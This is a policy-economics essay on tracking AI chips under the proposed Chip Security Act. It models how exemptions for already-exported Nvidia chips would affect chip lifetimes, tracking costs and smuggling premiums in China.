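When Nvidia first described its location software, it planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was still looking at options for older ones. Blackwell has more security features for attestation than the two previous generations, Hopper and Ampere, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, another Reuters report, published in The Standard. Nvidia now lists Fleet Intelligence as supporting Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, but with attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Ampere, which dates from 2020, isn't on the list.

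The H100 in the earlier demonstration is a Hopper chip, so a Hopper chip's location can be checked even without attestation in Fleet Intelligence, though Nvidia's tool then offers weaker evidence about which chip is reporting. An H100 owner could probably comply with the Chip Security Act through software plus an occasional inspection. The owner of an Ampere chip might have to rely on inspections alone. Inspecting chips is much easier than fitting a scrubber to a boiler from 1965, but inspecting many small data centres costs more per chip than inspecting a large one.

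In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account needs some caution. But Nvidia's decision to make its own tool compulsory for some customers suggests that at least a basic version works.

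Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, found in September that pings were also the cheapest option. Older chips that cannot use pings would be left with the more expensive methods.

### How many chips would be left out?

An untracked chip is one that no registry or location check covers. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but some individual data centres hold more than that, so most AI chips are untracked. Most of these untracked chips are legal. They are either in the United States, where the Chip Security Act would not apply, or owned by foreign companies that bought them with permission.

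Smuggled chips aren't exempt, since moving them to China already broke the law, but they are also outside any official record. California Insider's *Senate passes legislation to create whistleblower program to stop smuggling* describes one alleged scheme from 2023, in which a man in Atlanta ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million on behalf of a company in Thailand. Of these, 600 contained restricted chips. If each held eight, a common number for AI servers, that would be 4,800 chips. This case alone can't give a total for all smuggling.

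Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the diversion authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. That comparison leaves out any undiscovered diversion. It also uses all of China's capacity, when a comparison with China's supply of equally advanced chips would be more useful for export controls.

The exempt stock abroad is easier to reason about. Suppose that exports multiply by g every year and nobody retires a chip. Then n years after the rule starts, the share of chips abroad that predate it is

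share = 1/gⁿ

provided exports had been growing at the same rate for a long time before the rule. The last row of the table instead assumes steady exports and an initial stock equal to five years of them.

| Growth in exports | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 50% a year | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| None | 83% | 71% | 63% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They count chips, and the exempt share of computing power would fall more quickly because newer chips are faster. They also overstate the exempt share because some old chips would move and come under the rule. Old power plants stayed important for decades because utilities added capacity slowly, and exempt chips would stay important that long only if sales stopped growing.

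The June version also gives Commerce up to a year after the law passes to write the rule, and chips exported in the meantime would probably be exempt unless they moved again. If exports double every year, the exempt stock would double over a full year, compared with growth of about 41% over the 180 days allowed by the original 2025 bill. However, many of the chips exported during the wait would probably be Blackwell or Vera Rubin, which already support the full version of Nvidia's software. Commerce or Nvidia could bring those chips under location checks later without replacing any hardware.

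## Would exempt AI chips be kept in use longer?

Exemption would probably keep chips in use only days or weeks longer. Owners retire boilers when upkeep becomes too expensive, but they usually retire chips because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Tracking would still give owners a reason to delay replacing exempt chips if it made new chips more expensive to own. This effect of tracking is an inference, because the research on chip lifetimes covers prices, power and accounting but not tracking rules.

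### When an owner switches off a chip

Suppose that a new chip rents for R₀ dollars an hour, and that its rent falls at a steady rate g as better chips arrive. Electricity, cooling and space cost k dollars an hour. The owner switches the chip off at the age T when the rent only just covers those costs:

R₀·e^(−gT) = k, which gives T = ln(R₀/k)/g

If tracking raises the price of computing by a fraction x, an exempt chip earns the higher rent without the cost of tracking. Its owner keeps it for an extra

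ln(1 + x)/g

years. The purchase price and running costs cancel out, so the extra time depends only on how much the price of computing rises and how fast chips become obsolete. The formula assumes that customers don't care whether a chip is tracked.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) compares the cost of storing AI-generated content with the cost of producing it again. By fitting a trend to data from the research group Epoch AI, it estimates that the price of data-centre chips per unit of performance falls by 30% a year, or g = 0.36. At that rate, a 2% rise in the price of computing would keep an exempt chip running for about three more weeks, and a 50% rise for about fourteen more months. These figures are illustrative, because rents do not fall smoothly and nobody has measured x.

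If a new chip rents for eight times its running costs, it stays in use for 5.8 years without any rule. Keeping it three weeks longer would add 1% to that, and fourteen months longer would add about 20%. In the earlier example of an ageing machine, the exemption added 19% to its life, from 30 years to 35.8. For an exemption to extend a chip's life by the same proportion, tracking would have to make computing about 50% more expensive.

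### How fast do chips lose value?

Other measures of g vary widely.

| Measure | Period | Change | g per year | Extra life if x = 2% | Extra life if x = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips, price per unit of performance | Long-run trend | Down 30% a year | 0.36 | 20 days | 14 months |
| A100 (2020), resale price | May 2020 to March 2026 | Down 84.2% | 0.32 | 23 days | 15 months |
| V100 (2018), resale price | May 2018 to March 2026 | Down 99.4% | 0.65 | 11 days | 7 months |
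| Chips from before 2020, median posted rent | October 2024 to November 2026 | $1.77 to $1.06 an hour | 0.25 | 29 days | 20 months |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, median posted rent | October 2024 to November 2026 | $1.35 to $1.60 an hour | Below zero | – | – |

The resale prices come from *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a project that runs a large language model on V100s bought for about $60 each. These prices are a poor measure of g for old chips, because a chip's resale price reflects only its remaining earnings and so falls faster than its rent near the end of its life. A chip can also lose almost all its resale value and still do useful work, as the V100 has.

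Sarı (2026) compiled the rents from the advertised prices of 75 providers, whose listings change from month to month. According to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, most rentals are private contracts of six months or longer, and advertised prices often lag behind contract prices. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) cautions that its sources can't be used to check the rental offers that price trackers miss.

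Rents for newer chips rose because demand exceeded supply. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By October 2026 even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

The formula has no solution when rents are rising, because no owner would switch off a working chip. An eight-chip A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour each chip uses about 8 cents of electricity an hour. A chip that rents for more than a dollar an hour would run with or without an exemption, much like the very profitable coal plants of the 1990s. The exemption could extend a chip's use only once rents had fallen close to running costs.

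Ordinary market swings are also much larger than any likely effect of tracking. If the H100's 38% rise lasted, owners would keep those chips almost eleven months longer, according to the formula.

### The dispute over how long chips last

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, so assuming a longer life raises reported profits. Amazon extended the accounting life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Amazon and Oracle moved from five years to six in 2024, and Meta moved to five and a half in January 2025, according to DSHR's Blog (2025). Amazon then went back to five years for some equipment and expected the change to cut its 2025 operating profit by $700 million, or about 1%.

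Critics think even five years is too long. The investor Michael Burry claimed in November 2025 that the largest cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), argues that heat and electrical stress wear chips out, and that a chip several times faster can make a three-year-old one uneconomic while it still works. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) adds that the market for second-hand chips is too small to absorb what Nvidia now sells.

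The evidence since then mostly points to longer lives for AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Microsoft's cloud service retired its older Nvidia chips seven to nine years after their launch. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that the cycle people once thought lasted four years probably lasted eight. Huang sells chips and Ornn sells data on computing prices, so both have an interest in long lives. CoreWeave signed its contract during a shortage, which may not last until 2029.

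The dispute matters less for the exemption than for company accounts. If a new chip rents for eight times its running costs but lasts only 2.5 years, g must be about 0.83, and a 2% rise in the price of computing would keep the chip in use nine days longer. If it lasts eight years, g is about 0.26 and the same rise would add four weeks. Even on Huang's estimate, a small tracking cost would add less than a month.

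Physical failure could make the effect even smaller, because an exemption cannot keep a broken chip in use. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of the chip stock fails each year. It bases this on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs ran for an average of 2.8 years before failing. At that rate, fewer than one chip in five would survive the 5.8 years in the example.

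Titan may be a poor guide to current chips because it operated from 2012 to 2019 and some of its units failed much earlier than expected. At the French supercomputer Jean Zay, operators run GPUs intensively for five to six years, then move them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). This suggests that chips are usually retired for reasons other than failure.

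### Scarce power and old buildings

A shortage of electricity could push old chips out sooner. CITP points out that a data centre with limited power has to choose between keeping an old chip and installing a newer one that earns several times as much from the same electricity. The old chip then has to do more than cover its running costs to stay in use.

Suppose a new chip using the same power as an old one earns $100 a day after running costs, and $30 of this goes towards buying it. The owner replaces the old chip once it earns less than $70 a day. If tracking adds 2% to the cost of the new chip, the threshold falls to $69.40, and the owner keeps the old chip about nine days longer. This delay can happen even if the price of computing stays the same, as long as the buyer pays for the tracking.

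Many old chips are in buildings that cannot house their replacements, though. Tom's Hardware reports that older data-centre halls typically supply about 20 kilowatts per rack, while Nvidia's latest racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. Having to rebuild the power and cooling for new chips is a strong reason, unrelated to tracking, for owners to keep old ones, and they continue to rent out the A100s already in those halls.

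### What tracking would add to the price of computing

Chips do not meet two of Stavins's conditions for a large old-plant effect. They last for years rather than decades, and the Chip Security Act would let companies choose how to comply.

Software checks would cost almost nothing per chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia's tool already covers, that is at most $10 each, or 0.025% of the $40,000 price that *To Store or To Regenerate?* gives for a B200. An exempt chip would therefore run for about six hours longer.

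That estimate probably leaves out the time of the companies' staff and lawyers, and it assumes that tracking doesn't slow deliveries. Delay could cost more than the software. If paperwork made every new chip arrive three weeks late, rents would fall three weeks later, and owners would keep exempt chips for about three weeks longer.

Physical inspections are a more expensive alternative to pings. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls them effective but labour-intensive, and recommends them mainly for high-risk exports. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. One of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (2026) in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only these two methods met their standards for security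 and accuracy. If Commerce took the same view, a company's written confirmation would not be enough.

If inspections cost $20,000 a year per site, that is $4 per chip at a site with 5,000 chips and $400 per chip at a site with 50. Large data centres supply most of the computing, so their lower cost is more likely to set the market price, and x would still be tiny.

The exemption could matter more for old chips at small sites. If a chip costs 50 cents an hour to run, or $4,380 a year, a $400 inspection raises the yearly cost by 9%. A rule that covered old chips would make the owner retire the chip about three months earlier. This could affect owners of Ampere chips such as the A100, who may have to rely on inspections.

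### Would the maker absorb the cost?

The calculations so far assume that buyers of new chips pay for tracking. But Nvidia already gives its software away, and its data-centre revenue passed $115 billion a year in 2025, according to CITP, so the cost of a $1 million system would be negligible. If Nvidia absorbs that cost, the price of computing doesn't rise, x is zero, and exempt chips retire when they would have anyway.

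In a shortage, old chips could also earn no more than before, even if Nvidia tried to pass on the cost of tracking. When buyers take every chip that factories can make, rents depend on what customers will pay for a limited amount of computing. Tracking would reduce the profits of chipmakers or cloud companies but not the number of chips, so rents wouldn't rise.

In early 2026, more expensive hardware did hold back supply. Memory prices soared, and server manufacturers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen. SemiAnalysis reports that some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new installations, which made rental capacity scarcer and raised rents on existing chips. It adds that higher rents extend those chips' useful lives.

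This is the closest parallel in the AI chip market to the old-plant effect, although SemiAnalysis does not mention power plants or tracking. Demand for AI was also surging, so it is not a clean test. Tracking by software would be a much smaller shock than a memory shortage.

### What could end a chip's exemption?

Coal plant owners avoided upgrades that might count as major modifications. Chips do not need overhauls to stay in service, so the event that ended their exemption would more likely be a sale, a move or a software update. Owners would then have a reason to avoid that event.

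Under the Chip Security Act, the trigger for a chip abroad would be a move to another country or a new user. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed a similar trigger, under which companies would notify the Commerce Department when a controlled chip changed owners. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that Commerce's November 2026 licence rule also covers transfers within a country, so a second-hand chip sold within Malaysia to a data centre with enough Chinese customers could need a licence.

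The more tracking costs, the more owners would avoid selling their chips. An A100 sells second-hand for about $1,900. If a sale triggered a $400 inspection every year for the chip's remaining three years, a buyer might pay up to $1,200 less. An owner offered $700 might keep a chip that another company valued at $1,900. If the buyer only had to install a free program, owners would have little reason to avoid selling.

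A resale trigger could even shorten a chip's life. Companies that train AI models often sell their chips to buyers with less demanding work, who may run them long after the first owner would have switched them off. If the rule blocks the sale, the chip may be scrapped earlier, much as the modification rule shortened the lives of some old boilers.

Some owners could rent out their chips instead of selling them. SemiAnalysis describes customers who already sublet part of their rented clusters. An owner might also sell the company that holds the chips. Whether either would count as a transfer depends on how Commerce wrote the rule.

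Operators sometimes have to move their chips. In April 2026 the landlord of a Malaysian data centre ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. An operator in that position might look for space in the same country, since moving its chips across a border would bring even the oldest ones under the rule.

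A software trigger would do the most harm if it came with security fixes, because an owner who wanted to stay exempt could refuse every update and leave the chips open to attack. Nvidia's current design avoids this problem because its location tool is a separate program that the customer installs. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool cannot disable a chip. But an operator who is not required to use the tool can leave it off.

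The owner of an exempt boiler could replace its tubes one by one and often keep the exemption. But an exempt server abroad would gradually lose its exemption as its chips failed, because each replacement chip is a new export and has to meet the tracking rule.

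## Would an exemption raise the price of untracked AI chips?

For most buyers, an exemption would add only a few dollars to a chip's price. A buyer who can lawfully own a tracked chip has no reason to pay a premium larger than the cost of the tracking an exempt chip avoids. A buyer who is barred by export rules from owning the chip, or who wants to hide it from a government, might pay several times the normal price. Nobody has measured either premium, because almost all AI chips are still untracked. The prices of restricted chips in China give some idea of the premium such buyers might pay, though those prices result from an export ban, not a tracking rule.

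### Buyers who can own tracked chips

Nvidia's B300, the most powerful chip of its Blackwell generation, is usually sold in servers of eight. In April 2026 a server cost about $550,000 in the United States, or $69,000 a chip, according to *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. If tracking software costs $10 a chip, a large data centre would pay at most $10 more for an exempt B300, or 0.015% of its price.

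Inspection costs raise that limit. At a small site where inspections cost $400 per chip each year, they come to $2,000 over five years. That is about 3% of the price of a B300, but more than the price of a second-hand A100, which sells for about $1,900. The market premium would get that high only if small operators bought every exempt chip on sale. If large data centres bought some too, the premium would fall to the roughly $20 per chip that they save over five years.

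An exempt chip could sell for less than a tracked one. The Commerce Department may recommend looser export limits for tracked chips, and a cautious buyer might worry that an untracked second-hand chip was smuggled or that a later rule will cover it.

### Buyers who cannot

A barred buyer has to compare an exempt chip with whatever other computing is available. The most that the exemption can add to the chip's price is

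premium ≤ the smaller of (A − M − P) and D

where:

- P is the price of a tracked chip on the open market;
- A is what the same computing would cost the buyer from the next-best source;
- M is the cost and risk of getting an untracked chip to the buyer;
- D is the extra cost and risk of getting a tracked chip there instead.

If tracking is easy to defeat, D is small, and an exempt chip is worth little more than a tracked one. The exemption is therefore worth most to barred buyers when tracking works well.

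Renting abroad used to be the obvious next-best source. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index by the startup Liquid Compute, cited in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (Bloomberg, in The Business Times). At that price, renting eight for a full year would cost about $504,000. If rents fell by 30% a year, in line with the long-run price trend for chips, renting all eight for their whole useful life would cost at most $1.4 million, or $175,000 a chip.

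In China the same server sells for about 22 million yuan, or $3 million, which is $375,000 a chip. The figure comes from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a weak source that relays a South China Morning Post report based on three resellers. Even if rents never fell, $3 million would rent the server for about six years, so companies that pay this much probably cannot rent what they need.

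The table shows these cases together, assuming that M is $50,000 a chip and that defeating the tracking would cost more than any amount shown.

| Buyer of a B300 | Next-best source | Most the exemption could add to the price |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful, large site | Tracked chip with free or cheap software | $10 |
| Lawful, small site | Tracked chip with five years of inspections | $2,000 |
| Barred, but able to rent abroad | Renting at $7.19 an hour | $56,000 |
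| Barred and unable to rent | The current Chinese price | $256,000 |

Commerce's November 2026 rule moved large Chinese companies from the third row to the fourth. It requires a licence to give such a company remote access to more than a set amount of computing power, about that of 200 B300s. A smaller customer may still be able to rent without a licence, so it has less reason to pay the Chinese price for a server.

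A developer might also want to avoid oversight in a country where the chips are legal, for example if a treaty limited how much computing a company could use to train a model. No such limit exists, so there are no prices showing what developers would pay to evade one. A developer with no other way to exceed the limit might pay a great deal for an unrecorded chip.

### Why exempt chips can reach the highest bidder

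A coal plant's exemption stayed at its site. Anyone who bought the plant could only run the old boiler where it stood and sell electricity to the same grid, so the exemption was worth what it saved there. Even the lenient modification rule that investors expected under Bush added an estimated $38 million in value per boiler, all of which went to the plant's owner.

A chip is small enough to ship easily, so its owner can sell it to someone in another country, or leave it in place and rent out the computing. Its price therefore depends on the highest bidder anywhere. The worry about exempt power plants was that they would run too long, while the worry about exempt chips is more that they would end up with the buyers the rule was meant to stop. None of the studies of old plants covers this problem, because a boiler almost never moves.

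Chips already in use can change hands quickly. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports, from interviews by CNBC, that sellers were offering thousands of B300s within ten days of the November rule. Their owners had planned to use them in data centres that rent to Chinese companies. One seller told GPU Mart, an online marketplace, that they were selling because of the rule. A Goldman Sachs note quoted by Freedom Bunker describes many of the GPUs on sale as already deployed.

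These were open sales, and nothing in the reports suggests that the sellers were looking for barred buyers. But the episode shows that a rule changing how existing chips may be used can bring them onto the market within days.

### Prices of restricted chips in China

The United States has never allowed sales of the B300 to China, so every B300 on sale there came through other countries. Reporters have asked traders about prices since late 2025. After The Standard's figure, the next is from the Financial Times, reported in TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, gives a trader's price from late September. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gives a price for early November, and Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly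 for sale in China* repeats prices quoted in the Washington Post from later that month.

| Date | Eight-chip B300 server in China | In the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.8 |
| September 2026 | $2 million | – | – |
| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | – | – |
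| Late November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5 to 7 |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 4 |

The ratios are rough because the American prices come from different sources and probably describe different configurations. The last two rows differ mainly in the American price. The rise in the Chinese price, to more than five times its level in late 2025, is more reliable.

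Still, these are asking prices. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, based on New York Post reporting, says that nobody had verified the listings and that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers.

The premium seems to depend on how many chips get through the ban and how many companies want them. The ban alone does not explain the premium, because the ban was in force both in late 2025, when the premium was only about 14%, and in 2024, when there was sometimes none. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cites a Financial Times finding that an eight-chip A100 server rented for about $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States, although the A100 was restricted too.

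### How prices moved when the rules changed

Prices rose sharply after American authorities tightened enforcement. In March 2026 they prosecuted a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia chips, and traders told Reuters that scarcity followed. But demand was rising too. According to Morgan Stanley, Chinese models' share of the world's token use (tokens are the units of text a model processes) rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. These reports don't show how much of the price increase came from enforcement.

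The November rule explains less of the price increase than its timing suggests, because the price had already reached $2.8 million a week before Commerce announced the rule. By then Nvidia was limiting how much capacity its cloud partners abroad could rent to Chinese companies, which may have pushed prices up. Traders may also have expected new rules.

The rental market gives clearer evidence. One reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 rents in China had risen nearly 10% since mid-November. Elsewhere, the Liquid Compute index fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November. Rents had already been falling during October, so the rule cannot explain the whole drop, but it makes sense that cutting off Chinese customers would raise prices inside China and leave spare capacity outside.

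There has been no good test of what happens when the rules loosen. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, stopped presuming that it would deny licences for certain chips to China and began reviewing them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The Insider reports that Commerce approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in the year. But although the US and Chinese governments had both approved the H200, an older Nvidia chip, it had still not shipped at the end of April because they disagreed over the terms. Reuters listed that uncertainty among the causes of the rise in B300 prices.

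### What the Chinese prices show about tracking

The Chinese premium is the extra amount buyers pay to have a chip in China. An exemption premium would be a difference in price between exempt and tracked chips sold in the same place, such as Malaysia. Almost no chips are tracked, so no such difference exists yet.

The Chinese prices do show that some barred buyers will pay far more than the lawful price. Today, traders can divert any new chip that a foreign company buys, so owners of existing chips have no special advantage, and the traders keep the markup. If tracking made new chips hard to divert, traders would have to bid for exempt ones, and some of the markup would go to the owners of those chips.

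How much would go to them depends on M, the cost and risk of getting a chip to the buyer. The table above uses $50,000, but M may be much higher. In late November, thousands of untracked B300s were on sale outside China while the Chinese price stayed around $3 million. If moving a chip cost only $50,000, traders could have made $175,000 or more on each one, even buying at the highest American price. Many would have tried, and the Chinese price should have started to fall.

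Perhaps there had not been enough time, since resellers reported delivery delays of several weeks or longer. But if M is $250,000, the most the exemption could add for a barred buyer who cannot rent falls from $256,000 to $56,000. M is the biggest uncertainty in the calculation.

There is also a limit on what buyers will pay. The trader quoted by the Washington Post said that prices rise when the American government or Nvidia restricts supply, but that demand becomes very low once prices pass a certain point.

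### Terms that would limit the premium

If the exemption ended when a chip was resold, as it probably would for chips abroad under the Chip Security Act, lawful buyers would have no reason to pay more for an exempt chip, because they would have to track it anyway. The rule would have little effect on barred buyers, since nobody reports an illegal sale to the Commerce Department. It would affect them only if officials could tell that a chip had left its last lawful owner.

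Finding exempt chips that go missing requires a record of who holds them when the rule starts. A government could exempt only chips declared by serial number, apply the full tracking rule to the rest, and compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Later inspections, which cost only a few dollars per chip at a large site, would reveal any missing chips. Nobody kept a list of exempt coal boilers, and researchers had to reconstruct one decades later.

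Existing reports do not provide such a record. Under the November rule, suppliers need a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. If the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, the supplier does not need a licence but must file monthly reports. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* lists the required details: the companies involved, the destination, the product, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, and the reports cover only new transactions.

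An end date on the exemption would lower the premium lawful buyers pay, because fewer exempt years would remain. It might not affect what barred buyers pay, since the date doesn't matter to them once a chip is in a country that ignores the rule. An end date could even encourage owners to sell early, while their chips are still hard to trace.

Commerce has already used something close to a temporary exemption. In May 2026 it clarified that exports of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China needed a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) added that, "until further notice", honest data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips because of the guidance. Because this exemption can end at any time, it is worth less to a buyer than a permanent one would be.

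The November rule covers chips that are already installed as well as new shipments, although news reports described it as a condition on new shipments. An operator that was giving Chinese companies large-scale access before the rule has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. A data centre that starts providing such access later needs permission then, even for old chips. The sell-off of B300s began within days, which suggests that a government should record existing chips before it announces a deadline.

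A rule could exempt fewer chips by requiring Nvidia's software tool on Hopper and newer chips, where it already works, and exempting only Ampere and older chips. A barred buyer would not run the software, but a declared chip that stopped reporting would at least prompt an inspection. The remaining exempt chips would also be the least valuable. In dollars, the Chinese premium on an A100 is probably a small fraction of the premium on a B300.

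### Would the premium fade as chips age?

The premium may well be small and short-lived. Most buyers are lawful and would pay at most a few dollars extra for an exempt chip. If exports keep growing, exempt chips will soon be a small part of the stock abroad. Barred buyers also have other options, which may improve. Freedom Bunker reports that China's large technology companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers such as Huawei. An old exempt chip should also be worth less to barred buyers as newer chips do more computing for the same money. If a premium of $200,000 fell by 30% a year, it would be $69,000 after three years and $34,000 after five.

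Old chip prices in China do not fit this well. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James 2026) reports that servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price by June 2026, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight chips, that is about $10,000 each, or five times the usual second-hand price. This somewhat overstates the premium, because a server contains other expensive parts and $82,000 was the top price. Even so, the A100's percentage premium was probably at least as large as the B300's that month. In early December a Shenzhen reseller said B300 servers had long been out of stock, which left the H200, the H100 and the A100 as the best chips available.

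An old chip becomes obsolete when its users can get better ones. On the open market that happens every year or two. But an effective tracking rule would keep better chips out of a market supplied mainly through diversion. Exempt chips there would then lose value only as fast as Chinese chips improved or buyers found other ways to get computing. If that made the premium fall by 10% a year instead of 30%, a $200,000 premium would still be $118,000 after five years.

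So the better the tracking of new chips, the longer the premium on exempt ones could last. Lawful sales would shorten it. If the approved H200s began to arrive in China in large numbers, few companies there would have a reason to pay $10,000 for an A100.
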